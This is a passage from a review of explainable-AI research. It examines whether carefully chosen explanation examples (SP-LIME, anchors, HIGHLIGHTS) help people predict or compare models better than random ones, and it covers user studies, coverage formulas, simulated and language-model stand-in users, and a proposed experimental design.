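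In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If 60% of choices were right with random clips, 78% would be right with HIGHLIGHTS. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001, but its test statistic, 6.93, corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant. The advantage was significant only for the pair of agents of medium difficulty. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

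The study also tested the first five clips of a game, which is what users see if they watch from the start and soon stop. These clips were far worse than HIGHLIGHTS, with an odds ratio of 12, and misled people about the easiest pair of agents. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, which made it look reckless. Randomly selected clips are therefore a much tougher control than the first clips.

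The second experiment, with 48 people, produced clearer results. Compared with random clips, the odds ratio was 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the differences were significant for all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair. Participants could see different random summaries, so one unlucky set of random clips doesn't explain the result.

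The reasons participants gave suggest how the clips helped. On the hardest pair of agents, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV often mentioned that a ghost had caught the weaker agent or that the better one had eaten ghosts. A single event like this could decide a participant's choice, but it can mislead if it is rare, and Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely each situation is. Participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident.

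*I Don't Think So* (2021) cites further evidence that HIGHLIGHTS helps people understand what agents can do, but notes that the algorithm summarises each agent separately. Two agents that act alike at the moments each rates as important will therefore have similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. For comparing agents, it may be better to choose situations in which they would act differently, as Amir and Amir also suggest. The same approach would apply to comparing two classifiers.

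Later studies of agents do not always include a random control. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that its summaries helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinate more than diagrams that highlight each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. Such diagrams can mislead because what each agent usually does may not be what the team usually does together. The study supports showing joint behaviour, but it does not show whether a few random episodes would have worked as well.

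### Recognising a fault and learning a pattern

Chosen examples helped most when people had to compare two models or find bad words. In such tasks, one revealing example can be enough, and a good selection method makes the user more likely to see one. Chosen examples helped little or not at all when people had to learn a pattern and apply it to new cases, as with the hotel reviews and the forecasts about propaganda. The pilot study with the animal photographs is an exception, since participants classified new photographs better after seeing chosen examples, but it had only four participants and so is weak evidence.

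The division is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in their models, materials and ways of choosing. To test it, researchers could show everyone the same chosen and random sets, then ask half of the participants to pick the better model and the other half to predict a model's outputs. They could also borrow the design of *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which uses important or random situations, with or without an explanation of each decision. With classifiers, this design would show whether choosing the examples helps by itself or only with explanations.

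The table includes both the simulations and the studies with people. The 39% is the upper limit calculated above.

| Task | Selection rule | Control | Sample | Result, chosen against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better review classifier (simulated) | SP-LIME | Random pick | 800 runs | Better, especially with few examples |
| Cover re-arrest cases with ten rules (simulated) | Submodular pick of anchors | Random rules | One model | About 50% against at most 39% |
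| Choose the better newsgroup classifier | SP-LIME | Random pick | 100 people per group | 89% against 75% |
| Repair a newsgroup classifier | SP-LIME | Random pick | 10 people at first, 250 final classifiers | More accurate; 200 words deleted against 157 |
| Assign photographs to groups of animals | Prototypes and criticisms | Random photographs | 4 people | 87.5% against 55% |
| Forecast a propaganda classifier | Sentences nearest to the most influential prototypes | Random sentences | 540 responses in the whole study | 50% against 43.3%, no significance test |
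| Detect fake hotel reviews | Submodular pick or spaced repetition | Random reviews | 80 people per group | No significant difference |
| Choose the better Ms. Pac-Man agent | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips | 40 and 48 people | Odds ratios of 2.38 and 3.06 |
| Choose the better Ms. Pac-Man agent | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips | 48 people | Odds ratio of 5.15 |

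## Do coverage scores measure what people understand?

Submodular pick and most competing methods maximise a score computed from the explanations. For case coverage, for instance, to equal the share of inputs on which the chosen rules help a person, she must read and remember every rule and apply each one to exactly the inputs that meet its conditions.

A short formula shows what coverage is worth to somebody who does all this. Let $C$ be the case coverage of the chosen rules, $p$ their precision, and $g$ the share of correct forecasts she makes on inputs that no rule covers. If she has to forecast every output, her accuracy is

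$$a = C\,p + (1 - C)\,g.$$

Ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about 50% of the re-arrest cases, while ten random ones covered at most 39%. If the anchors have a precision of 0.95 and people guess at random on uncovered cases, the extra 11 points of coverage add about five points of accuracy. But people usually do better than random guessing. The students Hase and Bansal tested were right on 63% of film reviews and 71% of income records before they saw any explanation. If $g$, people's accuracy on uncovered cases, is 0.7, the gain shrinks to just under three points. The real gain could be larger because 39% is an upper limit, but accuracy always rises by less than coverage does.

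Forgetting can change which set of rules is best. In the earlier example with ten cases, submodular pick chose rules A and D, which together cover eight cases, over A and B, which cover only six because they share four. Now suppose the user remembers each rule with probability $q$, independently of the others. On average, she can apply A and D to $8q$ cases, and A and B to $10q - 4q^2$. A and B are better when $q$ is below 0.5, because she has two chances to remember a rule for the four shared cases. At $q = 0.4$, for example, A and D average 3.2 cases, and A and B average 3.36. A designer could maximise this expected coverage greedily, since it also has diminishing returns, but would first have to measure $q$ with people.

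### Simulated users who apply every explanation

In a simulation, the researcher decides how the user applies an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained three kinds of model on data about incomes, re-arrests and loans. They explained every validation case, and a simulated user applied each explanation separately to the whole test set.

A user with an anchor predicts the model's output only when the anchor's conditions hold. LIME explanations have no such conditions, so the researchers tried two simulated users. A naive user applies the weights to every test case, however different it is from the explained one. A cautious user predicts only when the linear explanation gives a probability above some threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each model and dataset so that the cautious user was as precise as a user of anchors.

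| Data | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME user | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, cautious LIME user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 95.6–96.2% | 79.6–81.0% | 7.6–10.7% | 17.3–21.6% |
| Re-arrests | 93.4–95.8% | 65.7–76.6% | 1.1–6.8% | 1.5–17.3% |
| Loans | 96.7–99.7% | 77.0–80.2% | 16.6–28.6% | 5.4–12.2% |

Across the three models, the naive user is right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time, compared with 93.4% to 99.7% for anchors. The cautious user covers more cases than the user of anchors in five of the nine comparisons. But no real user could be cautious in this way, because finding the thresholds required the model's outputs on the test set. A user couldn't guess a good threshold either, because the thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models of the same data.

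The naive LIME user also answers every question, while the anchor user answers few. For logistic regression on the income data, an average anchor applies to 10.7% of test cases and is right on 95.6% of those. If the anchor user had to toss a coin for the rest, she would be right on about 55% of all cases, while the naive LIME user would be right on 81%. So whether anchors or LIME ranks higher depends on whether users may decline to answer, even before considering how real people read explanations.

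### What 26 students could forecast

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared the formats by testing 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The test on the income and re-arrest data had four steps.

1. Browse ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then forecast its output on ten random test cases.
2. See one explanation, either LIME or an anchor, and forecast ten cases.
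3. See a second explanation of the same kind and forecast ten cases.
4. Repeat all this on the other dataset with the other kind of explanation.

The students then predicted how a program would answer questions about photographs. They made predictions for 20 questions on each of two images, before and after seeing an explanation, with LIME for one image and anchors for the other. Throughout, they were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". LIME explanations had at most five terms, and anchors had one to five conditions.

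Each cell below gives human precision first and perceived coverage second, in per cent.

| Explanations seen | Incomes | Re-arrests | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | – | – |
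| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | – | – |

With one anchor, students made predictions for 43.1% of the income cases, and all of those predictions were correct. With one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89.2% of the cases, and 68.3% of those were correct. On the first image, LIME made people much more willing to predict but slightly less precise than they were without an explanation.

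Multiplying the two figures gives roughly the share of all questions that people forecast correctly. On the income data, people with no explanation forecast about 44% of questions correctly and 36% wrongly. Seeing one anchor left the correct share almost unchanged, at 43%, and eliminated the errors, which helps people who can refer doubtful cases to an expert. But LIME led to more correct forecasts in all six comparisons. With two explanations on the income data, LIME users were right on about 71% of questions and anchor users on about 54%, while both groups were wrong on about 8%. On the re-arrest data, users were wrong on 17% of questions with two LIME explanations and on 2% with two anchors.

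The second income anchor raised perceived coverage from 43.1% to 62.3% and lowered precision from 100% to 87.4%. The coverage percentages are consistent with 13 people answering ten questions each. On that basis, people made 81 forecasts after seeing the second anchor, and about ten were wrong. Rules with a precision of 95% would produce about four errors if people used them only where they apply. People therefore probably made some forecasts in cases the rules didn't cover, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

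Perceived coverage is also much higher than coverage in the simulation, where an average income anchor applied to 8% to 11% of test cases. The students may have seen anchors that covered unusually many cases, but the paper does not report the coverage of the ones it used. They may also have relied on the ten predictions they had browsed beforehand. Either way, the share of cases a rule covers is a poor estimate of how often people who have seen the rule will feel able to predict the model's output.

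Students made forecasts faster with anchors than with LIME. On the income data, a forecast took 13.0 seconds with one anchor and 28.5 with one LIME explanation, and 10.5 seconds with two anchors and 37.8 with two LIME explanations. The gap was smaller for two explanations on the re-arrest data (19.2 and 24.4 seconds). Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two incorrectly thought they would be more precise with LIME. Many students found a rule easier to apply than a sum of weights.

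Participants in this study saw at most two explanations of a model, and the researchers did not vary how they chose which ones to show, so the results are only about the format of explanations.

### When everyone has to answer

Hase and Bansal required a forecast on every input because scoring only confident forecasts favours very narrow explanations. They collected 2,166 forecasts on the income data and on sentences from film reviews, from 32 undergraduates, some of whom took the test twice. They tested LIME, anchors and three other methods.

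- A prototype model classifies an input by the most similar case it has learned and shows the user that case.
- A decision-boundary method shows a short series of edits that changes the output.
- A composite combines all four kinds of explanation.

| Change in accuracy after explanations | Incomes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 points | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 |
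| Decision boundary | +5.3 | –1.9 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only the gain for LIME on incomes is statistically significant (p = 0.014). When the researchers grouped the same answers by type of test instead, prototypes improved forecasts on edited inputs by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The confidence intervals mostly extend eight to 13 points on either side of the estimate, so the study could also have missed useful effects.

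On the income data, participants did better with LIME than with anchors, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the difference. In the 2018 study, students were far more precise on income data with one anchor than with one LIME explanation, but slightly more precise with two LIME explanations than with two anchors. We would expect LIME to do better on a test that gives no credit for declining to predict. For example, the model rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the model's output after an edit that replaced this word with "teary", among other changes. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help them, and only seven of 13 answers across all the methods were right.

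Hase and Bansal's experiment is often relevant to arguments about submodular pick, but it did not test that method. Everyone working with the same data saw the same 16 examples. Hase and Bansal left out coverage-based selection because they doubted its usefulness for text and because prototypes and decision boundaries have no comparable notion of coverage. They add that LIME and anchors might do better with coverage-based selection.

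### Metrics that run against understanding

Researchers have compared computed scores with human performance more directly for saliency maps. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed each of 166 graduates in information and communication technology one of three kinds of map. Grad-CAM colours broad regions, guided backpropagation traces fine edges, and LIME cuts out patches. For each of 12 object classes, participants saw three images with maps, then estimated how often the classifier was right on that class and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

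| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimate | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong forecasts on single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, while guided backpropagation scored best on the metrics. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. The three ways of evaluating the same maps therefore gave different results, although the differences in performance were modest.

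Kares and colleagues then checked whether each metric predicted how the accuracy of people's estimates varied between classes. Of the 21 pairings of seven metrics with three kinds of map, 12 showed a significant relationship, and in seven of these a better score on the metric went with worse estimates. For both Grad-CAM and LIME, maps that changed less when the image changed slightly, which designers consider desirable, went with worse estimates. Two metrics related to performance only in the expected direction. One measures how far the model's confidence falls when the pixels that a map marks as most important are blacked out. The other measures how much of the map lies inside a box drawn around the object.

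The analysis probably overstates the significance of these relationships, because it allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. Each metric also had only 12 values per kind of map, so one or two classes that were hard for other reasons could create or reverse a trend. None of the seven metrics is a coverage score, but the study does show why a plausible definition is not enough to establish that a score measures understanding, since there was a good reason for each of these metrics too.

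### Test cases change the result

The result of a prediction test depends on which inputs people have to predict. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared people who read a written report of explanations with people who chose questions in a chat window. In a preliminary study with 80 students, each lesson ended with a randomly chosen test case, and these cases differed so much from the taught ones that students could not apply what they had learned. Students also struggled to remember numerical thresholds, so rules such as "a credit score of 649 or less" may also be hard to remember.

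For the main study, the researchers switched to simpler data and replaced the random cases with slightly altered copies of the taught ones. Among the 107 people analyzed, the two groups did not differ significantly on these copies. The chat group did significantly better (p = 0.004) on a final test that used cases related to the taught ones, without the changes marked. The final test also came later, so the different cases may not fully explain the result. But measuring understanding only with the altered copies would have shown no significant benefit.

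Altered copies of the examples make sense for teaching, but not for testing the pick step. Suppose one group sees rules that cover 40% of all inputs and another sees rules that cover 20%. If each group is tested on slight variations of the examples it has seen, most test cases will fall within the inputs its rules cover, and the groups will score about the same. The test cases must come from the whole range of inputs to show the difference.

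The cases a model handles in use may differ from the data used to calculate coverage, so rules that cover half of the validation data may cover far less in practice. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had people make decisions with an AI's help on familiar kinds of cases and on kinds missing from its training data. People with the AI usually did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, and the gap was smaller on unfamiliar ones. The participants were trying to find the right answer, not predict the AI's output, but results on a prediction test could also differ between the two kinds of cases.

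Results for language models also depend on the questions. Hong and Roth altered yes-or-no questions in several ways, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds" or adding background facts. For the weaker of two model judges, explanations usually helped most when a key term was replaced with a related one. For the stronger judge, changing words like "all" was among the most reliable ways to produce a gain. Adding facts left the stronger judge little to gain from explanations, because it already forecast 62.7% of those answers correctly without one, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

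Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the validity of such a test depends on how researchers choose the altered inputs. Random edits can produce a medically impossible patient. Questions about very different cases depend on information the explanation doesn't give. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, a reader still can't predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill without knowing what weight the model assigns to the bill. They therefore used real records that differed from the explained one in at most two features. This is sensible for a single explanation, which should hold for similar inputs. A set of examples chosen to represent the whole model needs test cases that differ much more from the examples shown.

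### Language models as stand-ins for users

Comparing many selection rules with people is expensive, so it is tempting to let language models take the test. Mayne and colleagues had five models forecast the answers of 18 others, with and without the other model's explanation of a related answer. They divide the gain by the largest gain possible,

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}},$$

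so an improvement from 80% to 85% counts as 0.25. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect accuracy. In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five forecasters were wrong after reading the explanation.

These gains may not carry over to other forecasters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain themselves and found that the explanations, which were confident, specific and often wrong, helped weak forecasters but harmed strong ones. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), quoting the most influential sentence gave a model judge the most help, and rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose added very little. People may respond to fluency differently. The benefit also depends on the kind of task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped with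 forecasting news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions.

A more basic worry is that simulated users may ignore the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* balanced its test so that always giving the true answer would score 50%. Some simulated users scored above 70% on several datasets when they knew only the class names, so they must have shared at least 40% of the model's errors without learning anything about it. In one comparison, a description that linked the class "dentist" to teeth and dentistry scored the same as one that contrasted it with professors and scholarship. When the researchers hid the class names, the best explanation was one that simply revealed them. The simulated users were fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones might make more use of the explanations.

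*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains a stand-in for the user. The stand-in has the same architecture as the original model and learns to imitate its outputs, and the paper measures how much explanations improve the imitation. During testing, the stand-in also receives an explanation of each input, which a person facing a new input doesn't have. Like the simulated users in the 2016 and 2018 studies, it processes every explanation it receives, so testing it can't show whether people would.

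### How to test a selection score

None of these experiments compares selection rules by how well people can predict the model's output after seeing the examples. The study of fake hotel reviews varied the rule, but its participants judged whether reviews were real or fake, not what the model would say about them.

1. *The same explanations.* Explain one large pool of inputs with one method, and let every selection rule choose from it. Otherwise a better explanation method could pass for a better choice of examples.
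2. *Different selection rules.* Include random pick, with a new random set for each participant so that one lucky set cannot decide the result. Prototypes or a rule that allows for forgetting would make useful rivals to submodular pick.
3. *Several budgets.* Random sets catch up as they grow, so a single budget can hide an advantage or exaggerate it. Hase and Bansal note that researchers could also hold reading time constant instead of the number of examples.
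4. *Independent test cases.* Draw them at random from separate data, without regard to the examples shown, and give the same cases to every group.

Participants should predict every output and rate their confidence in each prediction, as they did in Hong and Roth's study. The researcher can then calculate accuracy on all cases, as well as human precision and perceived coverage at any confidence level. This avoids the disagreement over whether participants may decline to predict.

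Even this design mainly tests the selection method. Submodular pick could beat random pick because its rules are shorter or more varied, not because they cover more. To test the score itself, researchers could assemble several dozen sets of ten rules of similar length, with coverage ranging from 20% to 50%, and show each set to a few people. With $p = 0.95$ and $g = 0.7$, a perfect user's accuracy would, by the formula, rise by 7.5 points across that range. The shortfall from 7.5 points would show how much accuracy people lose by skipping, forgetting or misapplying rules. If accuracy did not rise at all in a large enough sample, maximising coverage would do little for these users.

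The study would need many participants. Suppose each person answers 20 questions and gets about 70% right, and their scores differ only by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would then require about 66 people per group, and a difference of three points would require about 183. Comparing three selection rules at three budgets would take around 1,650 people for the smaller difference, and more if some participants are better at the task than others. The study would still cover only one model, and a selection rule's advantage may depend on how common the model's faults are.
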